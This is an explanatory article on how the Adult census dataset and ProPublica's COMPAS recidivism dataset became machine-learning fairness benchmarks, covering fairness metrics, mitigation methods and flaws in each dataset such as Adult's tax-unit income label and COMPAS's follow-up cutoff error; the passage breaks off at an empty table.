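# The Adult and COMPAS datasets as fairness benchmarks

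## What a fairness benchmark is and how Adult and COMPAS became the usual ones

Adult and COMPAS are the two datasets on which machine-learning researchers most often test methods for making predictions fairer between groups of people. Adult holds answers to a United States census survey from 1994. The task is to predict whether a person's income exceeds $50,000 a year from details such as age, education and occupation. COMPAS holds records of defendants in Broward County, Florida, who received a risk score in 2013 or 2014 from a commercial tool of the same name (short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions). The task is to predict whether police arrested the defendant again within two years. Adult began as a general exercise for prediction programs and COMPAS came out of a journalistic investigation; researchers adopted both for testing fairness methods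 later.

In machine learning, a benchmark is a dataset with a fixed prediction task, which lets different researchers compare their methods on the same records. *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) dates this practice to the late 1980s and gives some of the credit to the UCI Machine Learning Repository, a public archive that opened in 1987 and supplied each dataset with a fixed split between training and testing records. The score on an ordinary benchmark is usually accuracy, the share of predictions that are correct. A fairness benchmark also needs a column recording each person's group and a second score measuring how differently the model treats the groups.

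In the usual experiment, a researcher trains an ordinary model on part of the data, has it predict the outcomes of the people held back, and records its accuracy and the gap between two groups. The researcher then applies a mitigation method, which is a procedure meant to shrink the gap, and measures both numbers again. Angelozzi and Arcolezi (2026), in *Where to Intervene?*, label these two runs, which use the same data, "Baseline" and "Fair-only". The method looks good if the gap falls a lot and accuracy falls a little. Kher, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers*, score a model as its accuracy minus λ times its gap (minus any cost of running it). λ sets how much accuracy a smaller gap is worth. They are explicit that it expresses a policy preference, and data can't determine it.

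### Measuring a gap on twenty people

Suppose a lender has twenty borrowers, ten in group A and ten in group B. Group membership is the protected attribute, a recorded personal characteristic (in practice sex, race or age) across which the researcher measures fairness. Group A is the privileged group, the one the study treats as advantaged. The label, the recorded outcome the model learns to predict, is 1 if the borrower repaid and 0 if they defaulted. Comparing the model's predictions with the labels gives four counts for each group, which make up that group's confusion matrix.

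| | Repaid, predicted 1 (true positive) | Repaid, predicted 0 (false negative) | Defaulted, predicted 1 (false positive) | Defaulted, predicted 0 (true negative) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Group B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 8 |

Several rates follow from the counts:

- The base rate is the share of a group whose label is 1: 5 in 10 for A, 2 in 10 for B. It depends on the data alone and would be the same under any model.
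- The true positive rate is the share of people with label 1 whom the model predicts 1. That is 4 of 5 in group A (0.8) and 1 of 2 in group B (0.5). The false negative rate is what remains, 0.2 and 0.5.
- The false positive rate is the share of people with label 0 whom the model predicts 1: 2 of 5 in A (0.4), none of 8 in B.
- The positive predictive value starts from the prediction instead. Of the people predicted 1, it is the share whose label is 1: 4 of 6 in A, and 1 of 1 in B.

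The fairness metrics are differences between such rates. The demographic parity difference, which many papers call the statistical parity difference, is the gap in the share predicted 1. Here it is 0.6 minus 0.1, or 0.5, and it doesn't depend on the labels. The equal opportunity difference is the gap in true positive rates, 0.8 minus 0.5, or 0.3. The equalized odds difference is the larger of the true positive gap (0.3) and the false positive gap (0.4), so it is 0.4. Some papers average the two gaps, which would give 0.35, and the survey *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Hort, Chen and colleagues, 2022) gives a formula that adds them. Two papers can therefore report different equalized odds differences for the same predictions.

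Accuracy doesn't show any of this. The model is right about 16 of the 20 borrowers, and more often about group B (9 of 10) than group A (7 of 10), even though it turns down nearly everyone in B.

The equal opportunity difference also depends on which outcome is coded as 1. In the lending example, 1 is the favourable outcome, meaning the one that is better for the person. If the lender had coded default as 1 instead, the equal opportunity difference would compare borrowers who defaulted. The model correctly identifies 3 of 5 of them in A and 8 of 8 in B, so the gap would be 0.4 instead of 0.3, even though no prediction had changed. The other two differences would stay the same. The choice matters on COMPAS because label 1 normally means re-arrest, which is the unfavourable outcome. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet*, define their metrics with the favourable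 label, "no recidivism", as 1, so their equal opportunity difference on COMPAS concerns the people whom police did not arrest again.

### Before, during and after training

Researchers sort mitigation methods by when they act. Of the 341 publications that Hort and colleagues collected, 123 cover methods that change the training data (pre-processing), 212 cover methods that change the training itself (in-processing) and 56 cover methods that change the finished model's outputs (post-processing). Some publications cover more than one type.

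In 2009, Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders proposed "massaging", an early pre-processing method. According to *Learning Fair Representations* (Zemel, Wu and colleagues, 2013), a first model ranks the people in the training data by how likely they are to have label 1. The researcher then changes labels in the protected group from 0 to 1, starting with the highest-ranked people, until both groups have the same share of 1s. If the lender's training data had the proportions of the table, three people in group B who defaulted would be recorded as having repaid, and the final model would learn from the edited records.

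In-processing changes the training objective and leaves the records unchanged. Ordinary training minimises a loss, a number that grows as predictions get worse. An in-processing method can minimise the loss plus λ times a measure of unfairness, and setting λ to zero gives the ordinary model. Adversarial debiasing is a more elaborate version, in which a second model predicts each person's group from the first model's predictions, and training penalises the first model whenever the second is correct.

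Post-processing adjusts the outputs of a finished model, often by giving each group its own cut-off score. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, notes that this is practical for a company that buys its model from a vendor, because it can adjust the outputs without access to the training.

Suppose the lender makes such an adjustment for the twenty borrowers, raising the cut-off for group A and lowering it for group B until the model predicts 1 for four people in each group. Two people in A lose their favourable prediction, one who repaid and one who defaulted. Three people in B gain a favourable prediction, one who repaid and two who defaulted.

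| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 75% |
| Demographic parity difference | 0.5 | 0 |
| Equal opportunity difference | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Equalized odds difference | 0.4 | 0.4 |

A paper that reported only the first two rows would seem successful, because the gap is gone with only one extra mistake in twenty. But the third row shows that the true positive rate is now 0.6 in group A and 1.0 in group B, so the gap in that rate has changed direction and grown. Such selective reporting need not be deliberate, and opportunities for it are common. Hort and colleagues found 109 different fairness metrics in the 324 publications that ran experiments, and 45% of those publications used just one. Demographic parity was the most popular, with 136 publications measuring it as a difference, compared with about 90 for equal opportunity and about 50 for equalized odds.

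### How Adult came in

Ronny Kohavi and Barry Becker donated Adult to the UCI repository in 1996 for testing prediction programs on socially relevant data. The earliest fairness paper that Ding and colleagues found using it is *Building classifiers with independency constraints* (Calders and colleagues, 2009). Calders and colleagues wanted an accurate model whose predictions are independent of a given binary attribute, a condition also called demographic parity. They needed data that included such an attribute, and Adult records sex and race. A 2008 paper had already used another UCI dataset, German Credit, but it is much smaller (1,000 people) and never became as widely used.

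The paper that made Adult popular, on Ding and colleagues' account, was that of Zemel and colleagues four years later. Their method replaces each person's record with a set of probabilities of belonging to various "prototypes", and predicts the outcome from those probabilities alone. Training minimises a weighted sum of three terms:

L = A_z·L_z + A_x·L_x + A_y·L_y

L_z is the difference between the two groups' average probabilities across the prototypes, L_x is the information lost by replacing the original record, and L_y is the prediction error. The weights A set how much each term counts. If L_z is zero, the prototypes do not, on average, reveal which group a person came from.

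To test the method, Zemel and colleagues ran it on German Credit, on 45,222 records from Adult with gender as the protected attribute, and on a hospital dataset of 147,473 patients. They compared it with plain logistic regression and two earlier fairness methods, reporting accuracy and the demographic parity difference, which they called discrimination. The new method reached very low discrimination on all three datasets while keeping fairly high accuracy. A rival method, a fair version of the naive Bayes classifier, did quite well on Adult but considerably worse on the hospital data, so testing on Adult alone would have given too favorable a view of it.

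Zemel and colleagues' method became a standard baseline for later work. AI Fairness 360 and Fairlearn, two widely used software packages for fairness research, offer Adult as one of a few ready-made examples. By 2021, Ding and colleagues had found more than 300 fairness-related papers that used Adult.

### How COMPAS came in

COMPAS became a fairness benchmark more directly than Adult did. On 23 May 2016 the American news organisation ProPublica published Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016), *Machine Bias*, an investigation of the risk scores used in courts across the country, and offered the full data for download. The reporters wanted to know whether COMPAS, a widely sold score made by a company called Northpointe, erred in different ways for black and white defendants. Hardly anyone had checked, and Sarah Desmarais, who had reviewed 19 risk assessment methods with a colleague, told them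 of studies on racial bias in such scores, "The data do not exist." The reporters therefore built the dataset themselves from a public records request and the county's court and jail records.

The companion article, ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, reports results for 7,214 people with two years of follow-up, counting any score above "low" as a prediction of re-arrest. Among defendants who were not re-arrested, the tool had rated 45% of the black defendants and 23% of the white defendants as higher risk. Among those who were re-arrested, it had rated 28% of the black defendants and 48% of the white defendants as low risk. These are false positive and false negative rates, as in the lending example. The gaps are about 21 and 20 percentage points, so the equalized odds difference is 0.21.

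Northpointe disputed that this amounted to bias, and the argument drew in researchers. Barenstein (2019) wrote in *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* that the investigation "helped propel the interest and research into algorithmic fairness". ProPublica had collected the records to judge one existing tool, but the researchers who downloaded the file mostly used it differently. In a typical benchmark experiment, the author trains a new model to predict re-arrest, without regard to the company's score, and then tries to make that model fairer.

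### How often researchers use them

In *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022) counted the datasets used in fairness research from 2014 to June 2021. They searched seven major conferences and several specialist workshops for articles with words such as "fair", "bias" or "parity" in the title, and discarded those that used these words in another sense. Of the remaining 558 articles, Adult appeared in 118, COMPAS in 81 and German Credit, the third most common, in 35. More than 100 other datasets appeared only once.

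That is about a fifth of the articles for Adult and a seventh for COMPAS, but the sample includes work on images, text and search engines, where neither dataset would be useful. Hort and colleagues looked only at mitigation methods for data in tables. Of the 324 publications with experiments, 77% used Adult and 51% used COMPAS. They advised newcomers to include at least these two, to make comparison with earlier work easier, but noted that both had been criticized as benchmarks.

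Fabris and colleagues suspect that Adult and COMPAS became standard because influential work used them early, and each new paper that used them gave the next a reason to do the same. They also credit the datasets with some merits. The records come from actual human processes and include protected attributes. Base rates also differ between groups, which is useful because a mitigation method often has little to correct when they don't.

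These counts are old, but researchers still use both datasets. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025) covers 95 software engineering studies and finds Adult in 48 of them and COMPAS in 30, this time behind German Credit with 37. In 2026, Li and colleagues used Adult and COMPAS as two of their three datasets and called all three well-established benchmarks. Angelozzi and Arcolezi included both among their four. *FairSplit* (2026), which presents a new method mainly for images, uses Adult and COMPAS as its two tabular datasets.

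Narla, writing in September 2026, complains that most studies still test a method on a single dataset, often Adult, COMPAS or German Credit. This may be a slight overstatement, since two was the most common number of datasets in Hort and colleagues' survey. Narla's own study uses eight evaluations, and it replaces Adult with newer census data but keeps COMPAS.

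## What the Adult data contain

Each row of Adult describes one person who took part in the March 1994 round of the Current Population Survey. The US Census Bureau conducts this survey every month for the Bureau of Labor Statistics, mainly to track employment, and each March it adds questions about income and work over the past year. The 1994 round reached more than 70,000 households in nearly 2,000 counties, according to Fabris and colleagues. The Census Bureau divided the country into strata, picked a county or group of counties from each, and then drew a sample of addresses. Trained interviewers visited or phoned residents, who took part voluntarily, and typed their answers into laptops.

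The full survey file has about 340 variables for each person. According to *Current Population Survey*, the data archive ICPSR's description of that file, work and income data refer to the year before the interview, while demographic details refer to the time of the survey. Adult's users seldom mention this difference, but it means that the incomes in Adult are for 1993.

### Who got in

Barry Becker, then at the computer company Silicon Graphics, extracted the rows. In the short text file that accompanies the data, Kohavi and Becker explain that the aim was a set of "reasonably clean records". Becker kept a person only if all four of these conditions held:

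- The person was older than 16.
- Their adjusted gross income was above $100. This is a figure from US tax returns: income from taxable sources minus a few items such as alimony and some retirement contributions.
- Their survey weight, explained below, was above 1.
- They worked more than zero hours a week.

The rule on hours removes most retired people, homemakers, students without a job and the long-term unemployed. The income rule removes people whose taxable income was close to zero and business owners who made a loss. The survey had already left out people in institutions such as prisons and nursing homes. Adult is therefore a sample of people with work and taxable income, and it doesn't show whether one group has more trouble than another finding any job.

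The income rule also removed many married women because of how the Census Bureau recorded the tax figure.

### Rows and columns

Kohavi and Becker split the remaining 48,842 people at random into a training file of 32,561 rows and a test file of 16,281. Some rows describe members of the same household, but no column links them, so relatives can be in different files.

Each row has 14 features and the label. The ranges and counts here are those of Fabris and colleagues.

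| Column | Contents |
|---|---|
| age | 17 to 90, median 37 |
| workclass | Type of employer or self-employment, 8 categories |
| fnlwgt | Survey weight |
| education | Highest level reached, 16 categories from preschool to doctorate |
| education-num | The same 16 levels as numbers |
| marital-status | 7 categories |
| occupation | 14 broad groups |
| relationship | Role in the household, 6 categories, including husband and wife |
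| race | 5 categories |
| sex | Male or female |
| capital-gain | Profit from selling assets; zero for 92% of people |
| capital-loss | Loss from selling assets; zero for 95% of people |
| hours-per-week | 1 to 99, median 40 |
| native-country | 41 categories |

The education-num column repeats the education column as a number. The relationship column shows the sex of every husband and wife, who make up 45% of the rows. Deleting the sex column therefore does not make a model "blind" to sex.

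About 7% of the rows have a missing value, always in the occupation (2,809 rows), workclass (2,799) or native-country (857) column. Occupation and workclass are mostly missing for the same people. Many researchers drop the incomplete rows, which leaves the 45,222 that Zemel and colleagues used. Dropping them slightly raises the share of people labelled ">50K", which Kohavi and Becker report as 23.93% of all rows and 24.78% of the complete ones. These figures imply that only about 13% of the 3,620 dropped people had that label.

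The Census Bureau capped capital gains at $99,999 to make it harder to identify wealthy respondents, so someone who made $2 million selling shares has the same entry as someone who made $100,000. The cap can hardly affect the label, since a gain of that size nearly always puts a person above $50,000, but it distorts averages and any model that treats the column as an exact amount.

People tend to under-report their income in household surveys, and Fabris and colleagues note that the Bureau itself was concerned about this. In *Comparing the Current Population Survey to Income Tax Data*, Brady and Bass (2021) checked the survey's figures for 2010 against tax records and found that it "vastly understates the income of the elderly". The error in Adult may not be the same size, because its data were collected much earlier and only about 8% of the people in it are 60 or older. The direction is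 probably the same, however, so some people labelled as below $50,000 were likely above it.

### Sex and race compared with the population

The table sets the number of rows in each group beside approximate figures for the whole US population in 1994.

| Group | Rows in Adult | Share of Adult | Share of US population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 32,650 | 66.8% | 49% |
| Female | 16,192 | 33.2% | 51% |
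| White | 41,762 | 85.5% | 83% |
| Black | 4,685 | 9.6% | 13% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 1,519 | 3.1% | 3% |
| American Indian or Eskimo | 470 | 1.0% | 1% |
| Other | 406 | 0.8% | no such category |

Adult covers only people with work, so the employed population is a better comparison than the whole population. Roughly 85% of employed Americans in 1994 were white and 10% were black, which is close to Adult's racial makeup. However, women were about 46% of employed people and are only 33% of Adult. Something other than the rule on working hours must have removed the missing women.

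Some of the racial groups are very small, and researchers often merge them. Adult has no column for Hispanic origin, which the survey recorded separately from race. Hispanic respondents appear under one of the five race categories, and can be identified as Hispanic only in some cases, by their country of birth.

### What the survey weight is for

The column fnlwgt ("final weight") is the Census Bureau's estimate of how many people in the country each respondent represents, not a personal characteristic like age. A survey needs such weights when some people are more likely to be selected than others. For example, in March 1994 the Bureau added 2,500 housing units to the sample to get more reliable figures on Hispanic people, so each Hispanic respondent should count for less in a national total.

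Suppose a survey has 100 rows. Fifty rows come from an oversampled group and represent 500 people each, and 10 of these rows have a high income. The other fifty represent 2,000 people each, and 20 of these rows have a high income. Counting rows gives a high-income share of 30% in the sample. Counting the people they represent gives an estimated share of 36% in the population (45,000 out of 125,000).

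The Bureau set the real weights to add up to population totals it had from other sources. According to its explanation in Kohavi and Becker's file, it adjusted the weights to match the population aged 16 and over in each state, then the numbers by Hispanic origin, age and sex, and then the numbers by race, age and sex. Each adjustment partly upsets the previous one, so the Bureau went through all three six times, a procedure known as raking. As a result, people with similar demographic characteristics should have similar weights, but only within a state, which Adult does not record, because each state's sample has its own probability of selection.

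The raw weights are also hard to interpret. They average 189,664, so if each were a count of people, the 48,842 rows would represent more than nine billion people, which exceeds the world's population. The weights are presumably in hundredths, in which case an average row would represent about 1,900 people and the whole file about 93 million.

Using the survey weight as a feature is a mistake, because the model then fits patterns in the survey's design. No bank or employer could use the result, since applicants don't have survey weights. It is also a mistake to delete the column and still treat the rows as representative of the United States. The documentation for the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Census-Income (KDD)* (2000), a larger dataset from the same survey, says that the weight "must be used" for real analysis and should be kept out of classifiers. Deleting the column does no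 harm if the researcher only wants to compare two methods on the same rows. But a statement such as "30% of men and 11% of women earned more than $50,000" is then true only of Adult's rows. Even correct weighting would not restore the people whom Becker's rules removed.

### How Ding and colleagues rebuilt the dataset

For 25 years, nobody published the exact source of Adult's rows. Kohavi and Becker identified it in their file only as "the 1994 Census database", which could refer to several Census Bureau products. Ding and colleagues tried to find the source and rebuild Adult from it.

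They started with a guess. The documentation of the sister dataset mentions the Current Population Survey, and Kohavi had helped create both, so they took the survey's March 1994 file. They got it through IPUMS, a service that distributes census and survey records to researchers. That file offered more than 400 variables that might correspond to Adult's 15 columns (the 14 features and the label), and Adult's documentation didn't say which was which. For each column they went through the same steps:

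1. Search IPUMS by keyword for candidate variables.
2. Use the survey's documentation to translate the candidate's codes into Adult's categories by hand.
3. Take every row of Adult and find its nearest neighbour in the survey file, meaning the record that agrees with it most closely on the candidate and on all the columns already matched.
4. Accept the candidate only if every row of Adult has a neighbour that agrees exactly.

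The test gets stricter with each added column. Many survey respondents are 39 years old, so matching on age alone proves little. By the tenth column, a row of Adult must match a single respondent on age, education, occupation, marital status and so on. If the researchers had picked the wrong variable for hours, such as hours last week instead of usual hours, some of the 48,842 rows would almost certainly have had no match.

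Thirteen of the 15 columns in Adult matched the survey data exactly. The native country column matched only after Ding and colleagues changed the survey's codes for Russia and Guyana to "unknown". They don't know why Adult lacks these two countries. The survey weight column didn't match any of the weight variables that IPUMS offers, though one had a similar distribution.

Finally, they applied Becker's inclusion rules, except the one on the weight, because they had no matching variable. This gave 49,531 rows, 689 more than Adult, and they think the missing rule explains the difference. An exact match doesn't prove that a row and its neighbour describe the same person, but exact matches across thirteen columns leave little doubt about the source. The rebuilt version also includes each person's income in dollars, which the original lacks, so researchers can change the $50,000 threshold.

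### Whose income the label records

Most descriptions of Adult present the label as a fact about one person. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Adult* (1996) page describes the task as predicting the annual income "of an individual", and Fairlearn's documentation refers to what "an individual earned". Salimi, Gehrke and Suciu (2018) raised a doubt about this in *Bias in OLAP Queries*, while testing a program that looks for the variables behind a difference between groups. In Adult, 30% of men and 11% of women are labelled as above $50,000. When the program adjusted for other recorded attributes, the figures became 25% and 23%, and marital status accounted for most of the change.

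Adult contains more married men than married women, and married people are much more likely to have the high-income label. Salimi and colleagues concluded that the income figure comes from tax forms, which couples can file jointly, so it could be household income. In their view, Adult "should not be used to investigate gender discrimination".

The documentation largely supports these claims. Kohavi and Becker list the steps they used to convert the original data, starting with splitting a variable called "agrossincome" at 50,000. The UCI Machine Learning Repository confirms this on its page for the sister dataset, which warns that the sister dataset's label comes from "total person income" and may behave differently from Adult's, which comes from adjusted gross income. The survey file thus had a variable for personal income, but Adult's creators used adjusted gross income instead.

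The Census Bureau produced the adjusted gross income figures with a tax model rather than asking respondents for them, according to IPUMS CPS. The model simulates people's tax returns and draws partly on outside sources such as tax statistics. It also produced the figures for capital gains and losses. The filing statuses in IPUMS CPS's *FILESTAT* cover single people, married couples filing jointly, heads of household and people who don't file, but not couples filing separately. A husband and wife who live together and file taxes therefore normally share one return and one income figure in the model.

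The IPUMS CPS entry for the 1992 to 2010 version of the variable, *UH_AGI_A1*, includes the remark that the "value is from tax filing unit head". This could mean that the Bureau copied the couple's income to both spouses or that it entered it only for the head. Adult's rows support the second reading. The relationship column contains 19,716 husbands and 2,331 wives, a ratio of more than eight to one, and differences in employment are far too small to explain that. The other spouse probably had a zero in this field, and Becker's "above $100" rule then removed their row. This would also account for the shortage of women in the dataset as a whole.

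The figures for the few remaining wives fit the same explanation. In the training file, 48% of them have the high-income label, compared with 45% of the husbands. If the label recorded each person's own pay, it would be very surprising for wives in 1993 to have high incomes more often than husbands.

Ding and colleagues describe the variable as individual income, but their reconstruction alone doesn't establish this, because they never name the matched income variable in their appendix. They put $50,000 at the 76th percentile of individual income in the United States. But 76.07% of Adult's rows are at or below $50,000, which suggests that their percentile describes the same selected people and the same tax figure.

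The label is best read as the income of a tax unit. For a single person that is their own income, and for a married person it is usually the couple's. "Household income" is less accurate because flatmates, or a parent and a working adult child, can share a household but file separate returns.

The difference matters a great deal for comparisons between men and women. Suppose each person in a group of 100 married couples, 100 single men and 100 single women earns exactly $30,000. There is no pay gap, and nobody earns more than $50,000. If the group is recorded as Adult apparently does it, with the husband as head of each couple, each husband gets an income of $60,000 and the label 1, and the wives are left out of the data. The single people keep their $30,000 and get the label 0.

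| | Rows | Label 1 | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| Women | 100 | 0 | 0% |

The data now show a gap of 50 percentage points between people who earn the same. The real gap in Adult surely also reflects unequal pay, but the dataset alone can't show how much. A method that closes the gap between men and women on Adult therefore corrects, to an unknown extent, for who is married and whose name comes first on the tax return. Comparisons by race have a milder form of the same problem, because a group with fewer married people will have fewer combined incomes and so a lower base rate, even at equal pay.

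## What the COMPAS data contain

COMPAS is the name of both the risk tool that Northpointe (now Equivant) sells and the dataset that ProPublica assembled to check it. When a paper reports "less bias on COMPAS", COMPAS usually means the dataset, so the result doesn't apply to the scores that judges see.

In Broward County, pretrial services staff fill in the COMPAS questionnaire with each defendant, usually within a day of the defendant entering jail. It has 137 questions, according to ProPublica. Defendants answer some of them, and criminal records supply the other answers. *It's COMPASlicated* (Bao, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) cites the question "Is there much crime in your neighborhood". The software produces scores from 1 to 10 for the risk of recidivism (committing another crime), the risk of violence and the risk of failing to appear in court. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low, 5 to 7 as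 medium and 8 to 10 as high. Northpointe told ProPublica that the recidivism formula includes education and employment, but it keeps the calculation secret.

### How ProPublica joined the records

The scores alone don't show what people did afterwards. To find out, ProPublica combined four sets of records:

- COMPAS scores for everyone scored in 2013 and 2014, from the Broward County Sheriff's Office.
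- About 80,000 criminal court records, downloaded from the website of the county's Clerk's Office and running to 1 April 2016.
- Jail records from the Sheriff's Office for January 2013 to April 2016. County jails mostly hold people awaiting trial or serving short sentences.
- Prison records from the website of the Florida Department of Corrections.

The reporters linked the scores to the court records by first name, last name and date of birth. Researchers at Florida State University had used the same method in 2010 to test how well COMPAS worked in the county.

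A misspelled surname or mistyped birth date breaks the link between a person's records, so someone with a new arrest can appear to have none. If two people share a name and birth date, one can receive the other's criminal record. ProPublica found that data entry mistakes had caused some false matches. It checked a random sample of 400 cases and found 15 errors, a rate of 3.75% with a margin of error of plus or minus 1.8 percentage points. At that rate, about 270 of the 7,214 people in the two-year file (the version most researchers start from) would have a wrong match, though the margin of error puts the number anywhere from 140 to 400. Fifteen errors are too few to show whether mismatches are more common in one racial group than in another.

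In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, Barenstein reports an observation by Cynthia Rudin, Caroline Wang and Beau Coker that some people have high scores despite having no earlier offences and a non-violent current charge, while others have low scores despite long records. Rudin and her colleagues suspected that ProPublica's data lack part of the criminal history. But they also argue, in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* (2020), that the COMPAS scores may often be miscomputed. It is hard to tell whether a score is wrong or was badly matched to a criminal record without the questionnaire answers behind the score.

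The court records also cover only Broward County. According to the *Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions (COMPAS) Datasheet*, a short guide to the dataset, charges elsewhere count neither as criminal history nor as recidivism. Barenstein could not establish how people who moved out of Florida or died during the follow-up appear in the data. Presumably most of them are recorded as not reoffending.

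### From 18,610 people to 6,172

ProPublica received scores for 18,610 people and removed about two thirds of them in several steps. The table combines ProPublica's account of these steps with Barenstein's reconstruction.

| People left | Removed | Reason for the removal |
|---|---|---|
| 18,610 | | |
| 11,757 | 6,853 | Scored on probation, on parole or at another stage, not before trial |
| 11,001 | 756 | Unknown |
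| 10,331 | 670 | ProPublica found no court case to go with the score |
| 7,214 | 3,117 | No new arrest and less than two years of follow-up outside jail and prison (3,115 people), or no valid score (2 people) |
| 6,172 | 1,042 | Mostly an arrest or charge date too far from the screening date |

ProPublica restricted the sample to pretrial defendants because the county uses COMPAS mainly to decide whether to release someone before trial. The size of that first drop fits the raw score file, which *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) describes. About 68% of the file's 60,789 rows come from pretrial assessments and 31% from probation. Each row is one score, and each person has at least three. A third of the rows are recidivism scores, so the file covers roughly 20,200 assessments of 18,610 people, some of whom were screened more than once. Barenstein counted 688 people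 with several screening dates among the 11,757. ProPublica kept one date for each, and it isn't clear how it chose.

Nobody has explained the loss of the 756 people. They have the last person numbers in the file, from 11,002 to 11,757. The numbers don't follow the order of screening, and many of these people had been screened early enough to have two years of follow-up. The loss looks accidental. Barenstein also left them out of the corrected data, to keep the comparison with ProPublica's file simple.

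719 people have no court case, and 49 of them were already among the missing 756. ProPublica marked all 719 with −1 in the column that otherwise records whether a person had a new arrest.

The follow-up rule, which contains the error discussed at the end of this section, produced the two-year file. ProPublica filtered this file again for the parts of its analysis that needed details of the original charge. Responsibly's *Demo*, which reproduces the calculations in a software toolkit for checking fairness, gives the reasons. ProPublica had to guess which court case had led to each COMPAS screening, and it accepted a case only if the dates were within 30 days of each other. Otherwise, it assumed it had found the wrong offence. The filter also removes ordinary traffic offences, of which there were only two, and people without a score or a court case, who had already been removed. The 30-day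 rule must therefore account for nearly all of the 1,042 people lost.

ProPublica calculated its well-known error rates on all 7,214 people rather than this smaller sample, because the calculation requires only a score and an outcome. Many researchers nevertheless apply the filter to every analysis because it comes with ProPublica's published code.

The 6,172 people divide as follows, under the race categories of the Sheriff's Office.

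| Race | Men | Women | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African-American | 2,626 | 549 | 3,175 | 51.4% |
| Caucasian | 1,621 | 482 | 2,103 | 34.1% |
| Hispanic | 427 | 82 | 509 | 8.2% |
| Other | 285 | 58 | 343 | 5.6% |
| Asian | 29 | 2 | 31 | 0.5% |
| Native American | 9 | 2 | 11 | 0.2% |
| All | 4,997 | 1,175 | 6,172 | 100% |

The larger two-year file has nearly the same makeup, with 3,696 black defendants (51%), 2,454 white defendants (34%) and 1,395 women (19%).

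ProPublica also published a file for violent recidivism, with 4,743 people. It leaves out everyone whose new offence was not violent, even though those people should count as having no violent re-arrest. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), which uses this file, gives a base rate of 17.3%. In the larger sample ProPublica used for its own tables on violence, 736 of 6,454 people (11.4%) had a new violent offence. The omission probably explains much of the difference.

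Very few people in the data have a screening date in June or July 2013. The raw scores have the same gap, so it must come from the county and predate ProPublica's work. Barenstein found these few people similar to the rest, except that they were screened later after entering jail (3.3 days, compared with 0.6).

### The columns

The two-year file has one row per defendant and 53 columns, as the case study *Predicting Crime* shows. Most of them are dates, case numbers and duplicates. These are the ones that matter for benchmark experiments:

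| Column | Contents |
|---|---|
| sex, race | As recorded by the Sheriff's Office |
| age, age_cat | Age in years, and in three bands (under 25, 25 to 45, over 45) |
| juv_fel_count, juv_misd_count, juv_other_count | Juvenile felonies, misdemeanours and other offences |
| priors_count | Number of earlier crimes |
| c_charge_degree, c_charge_desc | Current charge: felony or misdemeanour, and a description |
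| c_jail_in, c_jail_out | Dates of entering and leaving jail |
| compas_screening_date | Date of the COMPAS screening |
| decile_score, score_text | Recidivism score from 1 to 10, and as low, medium or high |
| r_offense_date, r_charge_desc and similar | Details of the new offence, if there was one |
| is_recid | Any new arrest before the end of data collection |
| two_year_recid | New arrest within two years |

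The columns is_recid and two_year_recid are easy to confuse. In the two-year file, 3,471 people have a 1 in is_recid and 3,251 have a 1 in two_year_recid. The other 220 had a new arrest only after the two years were over. Using is_recid as the label gives a base rate of 48.1%, compared with 45.1% for two_year_recid.

The columns beginning with "r_" are filled only for people with a new offence, so a model could predict the label from whether a cell is empty. Leaving these columns in the features is a mistake known as data leakage, and it would invalidate an experiment.

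The age column has a smaller error. Barenstein noticed that ProPublica calculated age as of April 2016, when it collected the data, rather than at screening, the relevant date. The screenings took place between January 2013 and December 2014, so the column overstates everyone's age by roughly one to three years. A defendant who was 23 at screening can appear as 25 and fall into the middle age band, which affects any study that uses age as a protected attribute with a threshold at 25.

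### What is missing

The dataset contains hardly any of the questionnaire. In its reply to ProPublica, Northpointe listed several inputs to the score that the dataset lacks. According to Fabris and colleagues, these missing inputs include scales for drug problems and for education and work, the person's age at their first court judgment and their arrest rate. Outsiders therefore can't recompute anyone's score or test how a single answer affects it. A model trained on the dataset also uses much less information than COMPAS does. Its inputs are mainly age, sex, race, the current charge and a few counts of earlier offences.

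The dataset also has no clear record of who stayed in jail until trial. It gives the dates when people entered and left jail, but researchers have to devise their own rule for classifying people as "detained" or "released" from those dates, and Fabris and colleagues call such rules subjective. This matters because the county uses the score to decide on release, and anyone who wants to know whether a different score would have led to better decisions needs to know what the judge decided.

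Detention also lowers the chance of a new arrest, because a person in jail has little opportunity to commit a crime outside. ProPublica partly accounted for this by including people without a new arrest only if they had spent at least two years outside jail and prison. It did not apply this requirement to those who had a new arrest. Barenstein estimated that fewer than 2% of that group had committed the new offence in custody, and that removing these cases would lower the base rate by less than one percentage point.

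The COMPAS file gives each defendant's first name, last name and date of birth beside their race, charges and criminal history. ProPublica took no precaution comparable to the Census Bureau's cap on capital gains in Adult. The court records were already public, but a reader had to search for them one person at a time, and anyone can now download thousands at once. The defendants did not consent to this, and Fabris and colleagues note that public criminal records can harm people socially and financially. Deleting the names would not change the results of a benchmark experiment.

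### The cutoff error

In 2019, Barenstein plotted the number of people in the two-year file by week of screening and found nearly a thousand who were screened after 1 April 2014, all of whom had a new arrest. They should not have been in the file, because ProPublica stopped collecting criminal records on 1 April 2016 and so could not have followed them for two full years.

The cause was ProPublica's rule for keeping people in the data, which required either at least two years of observation outside jail and prison or a new arrest within two years. A new arrest makes the label 1 immediately, but a label of 0 is certain only when the two years are over. For people screened late, the rule can therefore include those labeled 1 but never those labeled 0.

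Suppose four people had their screening in October 2014, eighteen months before the data end. One has a new arrest by the summer of 2015 and the other three have none. ProPublica's rule keeps the first person and drops the other three, so the re-arrest rate among those kept is 100%. In the two-year file as a whole, the numbers are these:

| Screening date | No new arrest within two years | New arrest within two years | Base rate |
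|---|---|---|---|
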